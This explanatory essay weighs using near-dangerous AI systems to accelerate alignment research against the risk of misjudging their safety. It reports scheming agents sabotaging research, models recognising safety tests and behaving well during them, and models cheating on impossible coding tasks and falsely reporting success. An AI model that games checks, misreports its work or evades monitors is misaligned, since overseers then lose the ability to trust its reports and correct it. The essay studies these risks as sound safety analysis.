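# Scaling AI to speed up alignment research: the help from near-dangerous systems against the risk of misjudging their safety

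## The proposal and the danger it runs

AI alignment research aims to make an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. Researchers distinguish it from work on capabilities, which are what a system is able to do, regardless of what it is inclined to do. For example, one model may be able to break into a bank's network but reliably decline, while another would try if asked but lacks the skill. Developers raise capabilities by scaling, which here means using more computing power, data and training, as well as better algorithms.

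Some researchers and AI companies want to use scaling to speed up alignment research. They would build systems that are capable enough to do much of this research but that people can still contain, then use them to help make later systems safe. Critics answer that developers cannot reliably tell when a system has stopped being safe, so they may scale past the point where they meant to stop.

The proposal starts from the concern that there is little time to solve alignment. Companies have aligned their models largely through human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model toward the kind they rated highly. This works only as far as the raters can tell good answers from bad. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI acknowledged that people "won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than us", so its techniques would not extend to superintelligence,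 meaning AI far beyond human ability. The company thought superintelligence could arrive within the decade. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic gave a similar date for AI with an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution.

New safety methods would have to come from a small field, while AI capabilities may advance at an increasing pace. In his 2025 essay *AI for AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a loop in which capable AI systems do the research that makes AI more capable. If safety work still depends on human researchers, who are slow and few, they run out of time. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's plans, Shah, Irpan and colleagues find such runaway acceleration plausible and warn that it would leave "very little calendar time" to notice problems and react.

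Experts disagree about how much time alignment needs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, believes that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). The forecaster Eli Lifland thinks many years of slowdown are necessary, even with AI's help on the research (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026).

### Three meanings of buying time

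People who defend scaling on these grounds often say it "buys time." The phrase can refer to three different claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

The most common claim is that AI agents add labour. A company can run as many copies of an agent as its computers allow, day and night, so more research gets done in each month before the next model. The extra labour does not delay that model, and may bring it sooner, because the same agents can work for the teams that raise capabilities. Shah and colleagues list running experiments, creating datasets and building reward models (which score a model's answers during training) as tasks that safety and capabilities research share, and they expect AI to speed up both at roughly similar rates for now. If both double in speed, researchers do the same amount of safety work before each new level of capability as they would have done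 without AI, but in half the time. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) raises the worse possibility that safety research may be harder to accelerate, because safety is harder to measure than capabilities, particularly if a model hides its misbehaviour.

A different claim is that researchers need capable models to study, even if the models do no research themselves. Some failures may exist only in capable systems, and researchers could then study them only there. Jared Kaplan said in a statement to the US Senate that Anthropic exists in large part because many of the most serious safety problems might arise only in systems near human level. Amodei thinks slowing down in 2023 to study alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria, whereas current models offer much to learn from. The need to study these failures is a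 good reason to have such a model in a laboratory but a much weaker reason to release it, and it supports building models only as capable as needed to examine the failure in question.

Another plan is to get ahead and hold. A developer with a lead over its rivals scales to a useful level, stops there, and uses the lead to do safety work with the help of its existing systems. Carlsmith's reasoning is that if the world can sustain only a limited amount of restraint, a month of it does more good once AI can contribute heavily to the research than it would have done earlier. This is the only one of the three claims about calendar time, and the leads it depends on are short. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as writing that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead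 of Chinese models. Carlsmith also doubts his own premise, because restraint may be more like a skill that developers and governments improve by practising early than like a budget. He grants that a plan to race to the brink of danger and then stop deserves suspicion.

### The window and the false all-clear

All three claims depend on near-dangerous systems, which are capable enough to speed up research greatly but not yet able to cause a catastrophe under the safeguards around them. This range of capability is the safe-and-useful window, which Carlsmith calls the "sweet spot".

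Suppose an AI agent can run a week of experiments but cannot evade its operators. On Monday a researcher asks it whether a method for detecting lies in a small language model also works on a larger one. The agent writes the code, starts the training runs, repairs the one that crashes overnight, and delivers a report with graphs on Friday. It works on a closed network that logs every command, and it lacks the skill to slip past the monitoring or copy itself elsewhere. The researcher gains a week of skilled work for a few hours of attention. The agent need not be well aligned for this to be safe from catastrophe, though it might well make a graph look cleaner than the data justify.

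The upper edge of the window therefore depends on the safeguards as much as on the model. Better monitoring and tighter network security raise that edge. Giving an agent an administrator's password and an open internet connection could put it outside the window, even if the model is unchanged.

There may be no usable window. Carlsmith allows that systems may become able to overpower humanity before they become very useful to safety research, that progress may pass through the window too fast for anyone to benefit, or that developers may fail to get good safety work out of systems able to do it. He adds in a footnote that it may be too difficult to tell when a system is in the window. Windows on Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) raises a related doubt. Capabilities advance unevenly, so an agent could be a formidable hacker while still a mediocre researcher, and many companies deploy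 AI at once. There may therefore be no buffer between the first expert AI scientist and the wide use of AI agents where the stakes are high.

The opposing danger is that a system its developers place inside the window may already be beyond it, and that they then rely on this mistake to justify moving to a more capable system. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describe how this could happen through a chain of agents. Agent N and its human colleagues research how to align the more capable Agent N+1. They finish with an overall safety assessment, which estimates how likely it is that Agent N+1 is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). If that likelihood is high enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which then helps assess Agent N+2.

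Bowkis and colleagues distinguish three ways this could go wrong. The first agent may already be scheming and sabotage the work. The research may fail to find a way to align the next agent, in which case everyone knows it failed and the developer can stop. Or the research may look convincing but contain unnoticed errors, leading the developer to deploy a misaligned system believing it is aligned. Their paper is about this last case, which can happen even if no AI intends harm. In most sciences, later work exposes such errors with tolerable harm, but here they may be discovered only when the deployed system causes a catastrophe.

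A chain of safety assessments is harder to get right than a single one. Suppose, for illustration, that each generation's assessment has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly finding a system safe. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one over five generations is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. If the errors share a cause, they would tend to occur together, so the developer might be right every time or wrong several times in a row.

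The safety argument also has to change as systems become more capable. A developer can argue that a weak system could not cause severe harm even if it tried. Shah and colleagues accepted that argument for the models of early 2025 but warned that it might soon stop applying. Once it no longer applies, the developer must show either that its safeguards would catch the system or that the system would not try to cause harm. It is much harder to test whether a system would try to cause harm than whether it could.

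### From a minimal product to a company programme

The best-known early version of the idea is *Alignment MVP*, which Jan Leike wrote in 2022 while on OpenAI's alignment team. MVP stands for "minimal viable product", a business term for the simplest version of a product that is worth having. Leike reasoned that people might not be able to find a complete solution to alignment unaided, but they could aim for a system aligned just well enough to speed up research on aligning the next one. It would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, since it could work faster and try more things in parallel. The field had more ideas than people to pursue them, and automation would let an organisation make more progress on alignment by spending money on computing power.

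Leike's plan depended heavily on his view that evaluating an idea is often easier than producing one. A researcher who could not invent a good proposal might still pick the best of a hundred, or of a million, that a model had generated. Leike answered doubters that if people cannot recognise a good proposal even with AI assistance, they will not adopt a good one from a human either. In a later essay, Carlsmith points to a gap in this argument. People who read a colleague's work usually have good reason to think the colleague was trying to get it right, but they may not have good reason to think the same of an AI.

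Leike acknowledged the main drawback: a system very close in design to his minimal product might speed up AI progress in general more than alignment. He replied that machine-learning research was heading for automation anyway, so his project would not change the overall pace. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan*, an early critique, argues that such research assistants could push capabilities into unsafe territory before anyone had solved alignment, and that some necessary parts of alignment research may be very hard to speed up. Leike's reply defends a small team inside a company that will build the system regardless, but it is a weaker defense of the company itself, whose decision to build is in question.

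In July 2023 OpenAI adopted the idea as a company programme, announcing a Superalignment team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and promising it 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured to date. The goal was to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and run it in great numbers to align superintelligence. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, covers the same two stages of building a trustworthy automated researcher and then using it to help solve the rest of the problem. The team gave itself four years, until mid-2027. It planned to use AI systems to help people judge work they could not judge alone, to search automatically for bad behaviour and suspicious internal workings, and finally to train misaligned models on purpose and see whether its methods caught them. That last test directly addresses the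 risk of wrongly judging a system safe, though it can only cover kinds of misalignment that someone has thought to create. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024.

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind were less enthusiastic in April 2025. They see automation as a way to accelerate alignment research but do not make it their primary aim. They still expect "bootstrapping", in which aligned AI systems design and align later ones, to become a key part of safety if progress continues toward superintelligence. They add that monitoring and access controls can stop a misaligned system from doing severe harm but cannot make it do its best work, and that sabotage of novel research may be hard to spot. A developer could therefore contain a near-dangerous system and still get bad alignment research from it.

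By December 2026, AI systems were doing a substantial share of the work at the companies that build them. Within four years they had gone from struggling to write a sensible line of code to writing most of the code at the leading developers, as Amodei noted in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that they were surpassing people in one domain after another.

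### What each kind of evidence can settle

A company's heavy use of AI does not show how much safer that use makes its next model. Chan and colleagues propose tracking many indicators together, because each one misses something. Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, mainly cover software engineering and do not test how well AI chooses what to research. A high score also may not lead to faster work in a real organisation. When Chan and colleagues wrote in March 2026, there was little data on whether safety teams gain as much from AI as other teams do.

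Theory can identify the conditions the plan needs to work, such as how far safety research must keep pace with capabilities, but it cannot supply the actual values. Experiments that set AI agents to do alignment research show whether they can do it. But these experiments need a way to score the results, and the most important research may consist of hard-to-check tasks, which have no clear test of success and which people systematically misjudge. Trials that compare people working with and without AI measure uplift, the factor by which AI raises their output, and they capture frictions that benchmarks miss. However, they are slow to run, and the tools may be out of date by the time the results appear. Surveys are quicker and can cover a whole job, but they rely on people's estimates of their own speed. For conceptual and strategic work, which hardly anyone has found a way to score, researchers'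 own accounts of what helped them may be the best evidence available.

Those methods all concern the help AI systems give to alignment research. Testing how far safety judgements deserve trust requires comparing what developers believed about a system with what it later did. Incidents allow that comparison, but they are a lopsided sample because they omit misjudgements that have not yet caused trouble. The record of pauses and delays bears mainly on the plan to get ahead and hold, since even a tenfold speed-up in safety research would not show whether a company with a three-month lead is willing to give it up.

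## The argument for using near-dangerous systems, and a model of the trade

In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith starts from three capacities a society needs to develop AI safely, which he calls security factors. Safety progress is the ability to build more capable systems without losing control of them. Risk evaluation is the ability to tell how dangerous the next step would be, and capability restraint is the ability not to take it. Strength in one can make up for weakness in another. For example, a developer that does not know how to align its next model is still safe if it recognizes this and does not build the model.

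He contrasts the capabilities loop, in which AI speeds up its own improvement, with a safety loop, in which people use the systems they can already run safely to strengthen the security factors, which then lets them run more capable systems safely. The safety loop has to either outpace the capabilities loop, by making each new level of capability safe before anyone reaches it, or restrain it, by giving people the warnings and the means to stop in time.

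Human safety researchers cannot keep pace unaided unless the world holds capabilities back for a long time, and Carlsmith doubts that it will. On this basis, he argues that people should put as much AI labour into safety as they can, and save any limited restraint for the window.

Carlsmith's conclusion depends heavily on whether a long global pause is politically achievable. Someone who thinks it is can agree with everything he writes about the loops and still reject his conclusion. He attributes roughly that position to the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for its pessimism about superintelligence. They think AI labour will stay unhelpful or unsafe until humans make a radical advance in alignment, and that humans would first need to enhance their own intelligence while the world paused.

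Alignment research is only one use of AI labour in Carlsmith's plan. AI systems could also prove that important software has no security holes, which would make it harder for a rogue system to spread, or help design chips that let governments check one another's compliance with a pause. They could also improve forecasts of risk, which is a promising use because forecasts can eventually be checked against events. Each use may have its own window. If arranging and verifying an agreement to pause takes less capable AI than alignment research does, developers could get that help first and approach the window for alignment research more slowly.

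### Empirical research before conceptual research

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith adopts Leike's idea of a minimal product and requires it to match the best human experts. He used to ask how hard it would be for humans alone to work out how to align superintelligence, but he now thinks that was the wrong question. Building a safe expert-level researcher is no harder than building a safe superintelligence, and it may be easier. Humans might be able to build the researcher alone and need its help with everything after that. The plan does not require a handoff, in which people stop checking most of the work. They could let automated research run and step in when they find a problem.

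Leaving aside AI that deliberately misleads people, the main obstacle is judging the work. Much capabilities research aims to raise a number, such as a benchmark score. Ordinary science rarely has a single number to judge it by, but people can test its claims with experiments and check its proofs. In philosophy or futurism, people can do little except think hard about an argument, and they often fail to agree. Alignment research includes some of each. For example, experiments can test whether a lie detector built for one model works on another, but deciding what evidence would show that a system much smarter than its examiners has no hidden aim is largely a conceptual problem.

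Carlsmith would automate empirical alignment research first, because people can tell whether it is any good, and then use it to make conceptual research easier to judge. Automated researchers could run a huge number of experiments on methods for judging AI work. They could test whether AI assistants help people spot bad arguments, measure how a model's behavior on tasks people can check carries over to tasks they can't, or build models that scheme and see which methods detect the scheming. Once those methods were good enough, people would have grounds to trust an AI's conceptual work even where they couldn't verify each claim.

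The step from checkable to uncheckable work is the weakest in the plan. An AI with a good record on a thousand experiments may still write persuasive nonsense about a question that no experiment can settle. Experiments on how an AI's conduct carries over from one kind of work to the other have the same limit, because someone has to know the right answer to score them. Carlsmith himself doubts that AI assistance can take people far beyond their own competence. For example, he finds it hard to see how it would let ordinary crowd workers evaluate new work in string theory.

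A scheming system makes this harder, because it could do good work only where people check, or hold back its best ideas. Carlsmith hopes that scheming will not arise in the systems people want to use, or that developers will detect and prevent it. If both hopes fail, developers might still try to get good research out of a system that is working against them, which he considers "quite scary".

He takes some comfort from the fact that capabilities researchers also struggle to judge automated work. The same problem slows them down, and companies have commercial reasons to solve it. But this comfort is limited, because more of their work than of alignment work can be scored numerically. If AI automates research in order of how easily people can check it, it will automate capabilities work early, then empirical alignment work, and conceptual questions last, perhaps with little time left. Alignment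 is also a young field, with few experts to grade an AI's work and few excellent examples to train it on.

### Whether the window exists

Critics of the plan argue that any AI smart enough to solve alignment would also be dangerous. In their view, such a system would have to spend the equivalent of years thinking about the goals AI systems have and how they acquire them, and it would surely notice that its own goals differ from its developers'. It would also be able to do the work of many of the world's best AI researchers at great speed, and that ability alone might be enough for it to take control.

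Carlsmith thinks an AI able to take control would also be able to do expert-level alignment research, partly because a rogue AI would eventually have to align its own successors. This would mean AI becomes useful for alignment research no later than it becomes dangerous, whereas the critics think it becomes dangerous no later than it becomes useful. Both claims can be true. If they are, AI becomes useful and dangerous at the same time, and there is no window in which it is useful but not yet dangerous.

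Defenders usually reply that critics expect too much, because a system can help with alignment without solving it. They argue that weaker systems can supply a great deal of labour under close supervision, even if they are misaligned and know it. Defenders do not generally claim that such systems could do all of safety research, but they hope this labour would help people align a somewhat stronger system well enough to trust it with the rest. Even without a perfect grasp of human values, that system would be good enough if it were slightly better than the best human experts and reliably tried to do what people intend, including on work they cannot easily check.

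Critics answer that nobody knows how to give even a weak AI a chosen goal, and that a partly aligned system is hardly safer than a misaligned one. They also doubt that large amounts of labour can solve alignment. Many competent agents can work through the problem if it consists of thousands of manageable pieces, but if it depends on one or two brilliant ideas, they may solve only the easier problems around it. The history of the field does not show which is the case.

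The argument over labour raises the question of whether AI is improving faster at research than at sabotage. On the optimistic reading, models have improved quickly at programming and mathematics, while their rate of bad behaviour and their skill at hiding it have risen more slowly. If so, AI would double the speed of research well before it became seriously dangerous, unless misbehaviour and the skill to conceal it both jumped suddenly. But the harmlessness of today's systems is weak evidence about a system that could double the speed of alignment research, because nobody has observed such a system. Measures of alignment are also poor, as are measures of research judgement, the sense of which questions are worth asking.

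Progress on the research side has since been fast. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano points to hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems in about a month. Christiano once led alignment work at OpenAI, helped invent training from human feedback, and joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. But mathematics is the field where people can check answers most reliably, so these results support Carlsmith's order of work better than they support the idea that AI is ready for conceptual questions.

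The window therefore exists in a weak sense, since companies already get research labour from AI systems without catastrophe. There is disagreement about how capable a system can be and still fall within it, and in particular whether it includes the systems that would finish the alignment research.

### A year now against a year later

Even if the window exists, someone has to advance capabilities to reach it. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), by the London AI safety company Conjecture, opposes doing so deliberately. It argues that anyone who puts the chance of catastrophe from unaligned AI above 10 per cent should regard speeding up its arrival as plainly bad, and should require overwhelming evidence before making an exception. Capabilities work brings money, publications and prestige, so people will find plausible reasons for it more easily than reasons for caution.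 A single group can also act on such a reason without consulting anyone else.

Carlsmith, by contrast, places a heavy burden of proof on strategies that give up AI labour. That burden applies to refusing help from AI that people can already use, while Conjecture's applies to making AI more capable. A developer could consistently accept both by using its existing systems as much as it can for safety while declining to build the next one.

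Conjecture also responds to the excuse that others would soon make the same advance. If every safety researcher reasons this way, the small accelerations add up. And because early progress feeds later progress, a small push could bring the dangerous system much closer. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind alignment researcher who later became first author of the Google DeepMind plan described above, objected in a comment on *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* that if capabilities grow exponentially, compounding adds nothing. A sudden advance brings the deadline forward by exactly the time the rest of the field would have needed to make it. The "small" push in Conjecture's graph equaled a third or a half of all the time remaining.

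Conjecture replied that the graph was only an illustration, and that money drawn in early by an impressive result has longer to grow. Faster-than-exponential growth, which the capabilities loop might produce, would help Conjecture's case somewhat. If each doubling of capability halves the time left before a runaway point, a doubling made ten years before that point brings it five years closer, while one made two years before brings it only one year closer. But in both cases, the time saved equals the time the field would have taken to double by itself. The effect of an advance therefore depends on how far ahead of everyone else it is, and a leading company's advances are further ahead than most.

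Christiano replied in the same thread that faster progress now tends to mean slower progress later. An impressive new model brings in investment sooner, but building computing capacity, training people and developing products still take time. He thought it plausible that making AI look a year more advanced today would bring the dangerous systems forward by only half a year. The world would then lose a year of early time and gain half a year of late time. He also thought late time was worth more, because researchers can study systems closer to the dangerous ones and more people take the risk seriously. If a late year is worth twice an early one, the exchange breaks even.

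Both numbers are guesses, and the result depends heavily on them. If people recover only a quarter of a year, late time must be worth four times as much. A commenter from AI Impacts, a group that studies technological trends, reported preliminary, unpublished data in which large advances did not slow later progress, which would mean that little of the lost time comes back. Christiano himself thought acceleration had probably turned from helpful to harmful around GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, although he allowed that hindsight might prove him wrong. Conjecture put the turning point slightly earlier, at GPT-2, so in 2023 the two sides disagreed more about how much harm acceleration did than about whether it did any.

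The late period that Christiano had in mind seems to have arrived by late 2026. In the podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the risk of an AI takeover within a year nearer 10 per cent than 1 per cent, and well above 10 per cent if developers went ahead at full speed. He also saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year on the current path. His estimate of the takeover risk over three years is near 50 per cent if the companies take no proactive steps (EconoTimes, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*, 2026). If he is right, hardly any time is left later to make up for the time that acceleration uses up now.

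Christiano still expects to need AI labour. He told Patel that no single existing approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control, and that the hope is for AI systems to find the answer as capabilities take off. Yet he wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until their security is good enough to prevent theft. Constantin reports that Christiano thinks reaching that level of security could take six to 12 months. If a developer reaches the window and then stops, a rival that has stolen its methods can carry on. Staying in the window therefore requires security against theft, which by his account the leading companies lack.

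### Bostrom's model of when to launch

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts the choice between speed and safety into a mathematical model. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. His simplest version asks only whether to launch now or never. He supposes that the average person alive has 40 years left, and that a successful launch would bring medicine good enough to keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. At that rate people would live about 1,400 more years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

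(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97 per cent. The startling figure comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. If success gave people 60 years instead, the same inequality would allow a risk of at most 33 per cent.

Bostrom then considers delaying the launch. Safety research reduces the risk over time, but about 170,000 people die of other causes every day. Under most of his assumptions, the best delay is less than ten years. It is longest when research reduces the risk at a moderate rate, because a brief wait is enough if the risk falls very quickly, and waiting achieves little if it hardly falls at all. The best delay usually gets longer if people give less weight to the distant future or dislike gambling with their present lives. It gets shorter if life after a successful launch would be much better as well as longer.

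A more detailed version separates the time before artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists from a deliberate pause between building it and releasing it widely. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only its predecessors. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" once it is built, because researchers can then experiment on it directly and use its abilities in their own work. In his model, safety improves very fast for some weeks or months, fairly fast for about another year, more slowly for several years, and then hardly at all. The best pause usually lasts from a few months to a few years. If decision-makers can also choose how fast they approach AGI, they often do best to approach it faster than they otherwise would have and then pause.

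This model quantifies the plan to get ahead and hold. But the windfall is an assumption of the model, so the model is not evidence that real systems would provide one. If progress were slower after AGI arrives, there would be less reason to hurry towards it.

Bostrom also adds safety tests to the model. Decision-makers do not know how dangerous the system is, and each test fails with a probability equal to the system's true risk. A system with a 20 per cent chance of causing catastrophe passes 80 per cent of the time, and one with a 10 per cent chance passes 90 per cent of the time. A single pass therefore raises the odds that a system is the safer of these two by only an eighth. Such tests can identify a terrible system but cannot distinguish a fairly safe one from a fairly dangerous one. The best policy in this version is to release soon after repeated passes and keep working after failures,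 so the release date depends on the results. Bostrom warns that the tests are valuable only if leaders are willing to act on them. The model also assumes that the tests are unbiased, whereas a real system might recognise a test and behave well during it, so that its chance of failing would no longer reflect its danger.

The model counts only the interests of people alive today. In a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom explains that he left out an analysis aimed at minimising the risk of human extinction. He also wrote in a comment on the paper that he would not argue that concern for existing people alone is the correct standpoint. Someone who gives great weight to future generations would wait longer for the same reduction in risk, because a few years' delay would harm those generations very little compared with extinction.

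In Bostrom's model, the main catastrophe, if there is one, happens at release, although the background death rate can rise during the pause. This timing also matters for the plan to use near-dangerous systems, because a developer that has misjudged one could suffer the catastrophe earlier, while the system is still doing safety research inside the company.

### An illustrative break-even calculation

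A simpler model can include that earlier danger. Its inputs are illustrative round numbers, not estimates. A developer in this model can hold back for 12 months before building far more powerful AI. It could hold back now, with systems too weak to speed up its research much, and get 12 months of safety work. Or it could first scale to a near-dangerous system and then hold back for 12 months with that system's help.

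Suppose the near-dangerous system speeds up 60 per cent of the research tenfold and leaves the other 40 per cent at its old speed. Work that used to take one month now takes 0.4 + 0.06 = 0.46 months. Output therefore rises by a factor of 1/0.46, or about 2.2, and 12 months of holding back yield the work that used to take 26 months. The slow part limits the gain most, since output would rise only 2.5 times even if the system did its 60 per cent instantly.

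Now let the extra 14 months of work cut the risk of a later catastrophe from 20 per cent to 14 per cent. A developer that holds now avoids catastrophe with a probability of 0.80. One that scales first has a probability of 0.86 at the later stage, but it has to get there. Let q be the chance that the near-dangerous system is unsafe and the developer wrongly judges it safe, and let h be the chance that this mistake is catastrophic. Scaling first is better only if

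(1 − qh) × 0.86 > 0.80,

which requires qh to be below about 7 per cent. If half of such mistakes are catastrophic, q must be below 14 per cent. This q depends on the systems as well as on the tests. If 30 per cent of such systems are unsafe and the developer's assessment misses half of those, q is 15 per cent, and the developer should hold now.

The table changes one assumption at a time. Rows that change the amount of research assume that each extra month reduces the later risk by the same proportion as in the example, about 2.5 per cent.

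| Change to the example | qh must be below | q must be below, if h is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 7% | 14% |
| AI speeds up 80% of the research, not 60% | 12% | 24% |
| AI does its 60% of the research instantly | 8% | 17% |
| The developer can hold for only 3 months | 2% | 4% |
| The extra work cuts the later risk only to 19% | 1% | 2.5% |
| The later risk falls from 50% to 35% | 23% | 46% |
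| The later risk falls from 5% to 3.5% | 1.6% | 3% |

How much chance of misjudging the system's safety a developer could tolerate depends most on the size of the later risk and on how much the extra research reduces it. Widening the range of research the system can help with matters less, and making it faster at what it already does well hardly matters. If a system turned out twice as many papers but they were about the wrong problems, the later risk might barely fall, and the developer could tolerate hardly any chance of misjudging the system.

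The chance that a mistake is catastrophic matters as much as the chance of making one. If h were 10 per cent, scaling first would be better even with q at nearly 70 per cent, but if h were 100 per cent, q would have to be below 7 per cent. A developer that cannot improve its assessments can therefore still reduce the risk of catastrophe with better containment and monitoring. But it has to keep those safeguards in place after the system passes its assessment. If it relaxes them because it believes the system is safe, h rises in the cases where that belief is wrong.

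A high later risk makes scaling first look better, because a developer that expects a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe anyway has more to gain from extra research and less to lose by taking a risk now. But q and h would probably change with the later risk. Someone who expects later systems to be dangerous because training produces hidden aims should worry that the near-dangerous system has them too.

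The formula optimistically assumes that a misjudged system's research is sound whenever the mistake does not prove catastrophic. If the system's flawed work instead misled people and raised the later risk to 40 per cent, then with h at 50 per cent, q would have to be below about 11 per cent rather than 14. Repeating the gamble lowers the limit much more. If the developer passes through five generations to gain the same total benefit, and the errors are independent, q for each generation must be below about 3 per cent.

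Companies often add that a rival will build the dangerous system anyway. If the rival will do so whatever this developer does, the risk from the rival lowers the chance of survival equally under both options and cancels out, so the limit stays at 7 per cent. The rival is a reason to scale first only if scaling first would deter it from building the system or make its doing so less risky, for instance by giving it better safety methods.

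A third option is for the developer to hold for 26 months with its weaker systems and do the same amount of safety work without running the near-dangerous system. The case for scaling first therefore depends on the developer being unable to wait the extra 14 months. For a company whose rivals are a few months behind, those months are probably out of reach, and so is much of the 12-month hold in the example. An agreement that also bound the rivals could make the full 26 months possible.

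## How a safety assessment can be confidently wrong

In the break-even example, scaling first was worthwhile only if the developer was unlikely to misjudge the near-dangerous system. The developer cannot infer that likelihood from its own assessment, because a wrong assessment can look exactly like a right one. In May 2026, Bowkis and colleagues argued that AI-assisted alignment research is especially prone to this error, even if none of the agents involved is scheming. A scheming agent could also deliberately exploit any weakness in the process.

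### Tasks that people cannot check

Bowkis and colleagues sort research tasks by how well people can judge the results, using Jan Leike's terms. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing code for an experiment, has a clear test of success that experts agree on. A fuzzy task has no such test, though people may still judge the results well. For example, almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they could not write down a rule for doing so.

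The danger comes from hard-to-check tasks that people systematically misjudge. Their errors lean the same way, so asking more people does not average them out. For example, most nineteenth-century physicists believed without good evidence that light travelled through an invisible medium, the ether. They abandoned this belief only after Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905.

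Every safety assessment includes at least two hard-to-check tasks. One is deciding what a measurement implies about alignment. A developer wants to know whether its next agent would do serious harm given the chance, but cannot safely give it that chance. Researchers therefore rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, signals from inside the model, and experiments on small models trained to misbehave. Suppose a model answers honestly in 99 per cent of 10,000 tests. Anyone can check that figure, but it takes judgement to infer from it how the same model would behave when running a company's network unsupervised.

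The other task is to combine many such findings, which may share the same faults, into one probability. Bowkis and colleagues also mention deciding which lines of research deserve resources, since an assessment can miss a danger that nobody studied.

Tasks that look well defined often require judgement too. An agent that searches a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, what situations to create, how to interpret an ambiguous transcript and what to put in the summary. At first, people would make the most important judgements, setting the targets and writing the overall assessment. Later, agents would invent new measures of alignment and draft the assessments, while people reviewed the results, more as a funder reviews the results of a grant. A flaw in one of these measures would then affect every later study that used that measure.

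### Why reviewers may miss an AI's errors

Bowkis and colleagues expect reviewers to miss more of an AI's mistakes in alignment research than a person's, largely because of how developers train the AI. Training on human feedback removes only the errors that raters notice. On a hard-to-check task, it rewards a persuasive mistake as much as a correct answer. The remaining errors are therefore concentrated where reviewers are least able to catch them.

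Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the paper, compared this to the board game Go in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. A program that trains for long enough against one weak opponent learns tricks that beat that opponent, then loses badly to a strong player. Irving noticed the same thing in his own play as an amateur. Human reviewers also have a fixed level of ability, so an AI trained against them to do research may learn to get past them instead of doing good research.

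An AI may also make mistakes that no human colleague would make, so reviewers do not think to look for them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for scheming and saves it under the name "scheming_test.py", where the model taking the test can see it. A reviewer might spot that file name, but models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from very slight clues, so the wording of a test could reveal to the model that it is being tested without any reviewer noticing.

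Agents also produce more work than people can read carefully, so there are more errors in total and less time to find each one. Eventually, the method that aligns a superintelligence may depend on concepts that humans cannot understand, and then careful reading would not help.

The paper's remaining reason is that AI outputs tend to share errors. A thousand copies of an agent have the same weights, the numbers set during training that determine a model's behaviour. Agents from different companies often learn from similar data. Several experiments on AI judges, models that grade other models' work, support this concern. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. The effect was strongest for models from the judge's own company or family.

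Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much a panel of ten AI judges is worth. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they always err together. That sounds low, but it made the ten judges worth only about 3.5 independent ones. A standard formula for equally correlated measurements gives the same result:

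10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5.

By this formula, even an unlimited number of such judges would be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones. The most accurate judges shared even more errors, including when they came from different companies.

Using a different type of judge may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two kinds of AI judge tended to make the same mistakes. Looking for contradictions catches only some errors. A model that asserts both a claim and its opposite must be wrong about one of them, but *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) shows that models can share an error consistently, which leaves no contradiction to find. These studies show that agreement among AI reviewers is weaker evidence than it looks, but they concern grading rather than whole alignment projects, so they do not show how often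 agents' research would fail together.

Current models also make plenty of mistakes that people catch. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests from April 2026 that used impossible coding tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 45 per cent of cases, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 per cent. The testers could easily recognise this behaviour because they knew the tasks were impossible, but on an open research question they would not know whether the task could be done. The claim that errors will be harder to see in harder work is still a prediction, though a reasonable one.

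### The comparison with hiring

Rohin Shah compares AI-driven alignment research to hiring. A research leader wants to hire the most competent people available, including people more competent than the leader, because they will probably do better work. But the leader might hire someone whose work looks good only because the leader is bad at judging it. Shah thinks this risk is more severe with AI, but he does not think it changes the basic approach. He also does not see using AI for alignment research as a safety plan in itself, just as hiring people would not be one.

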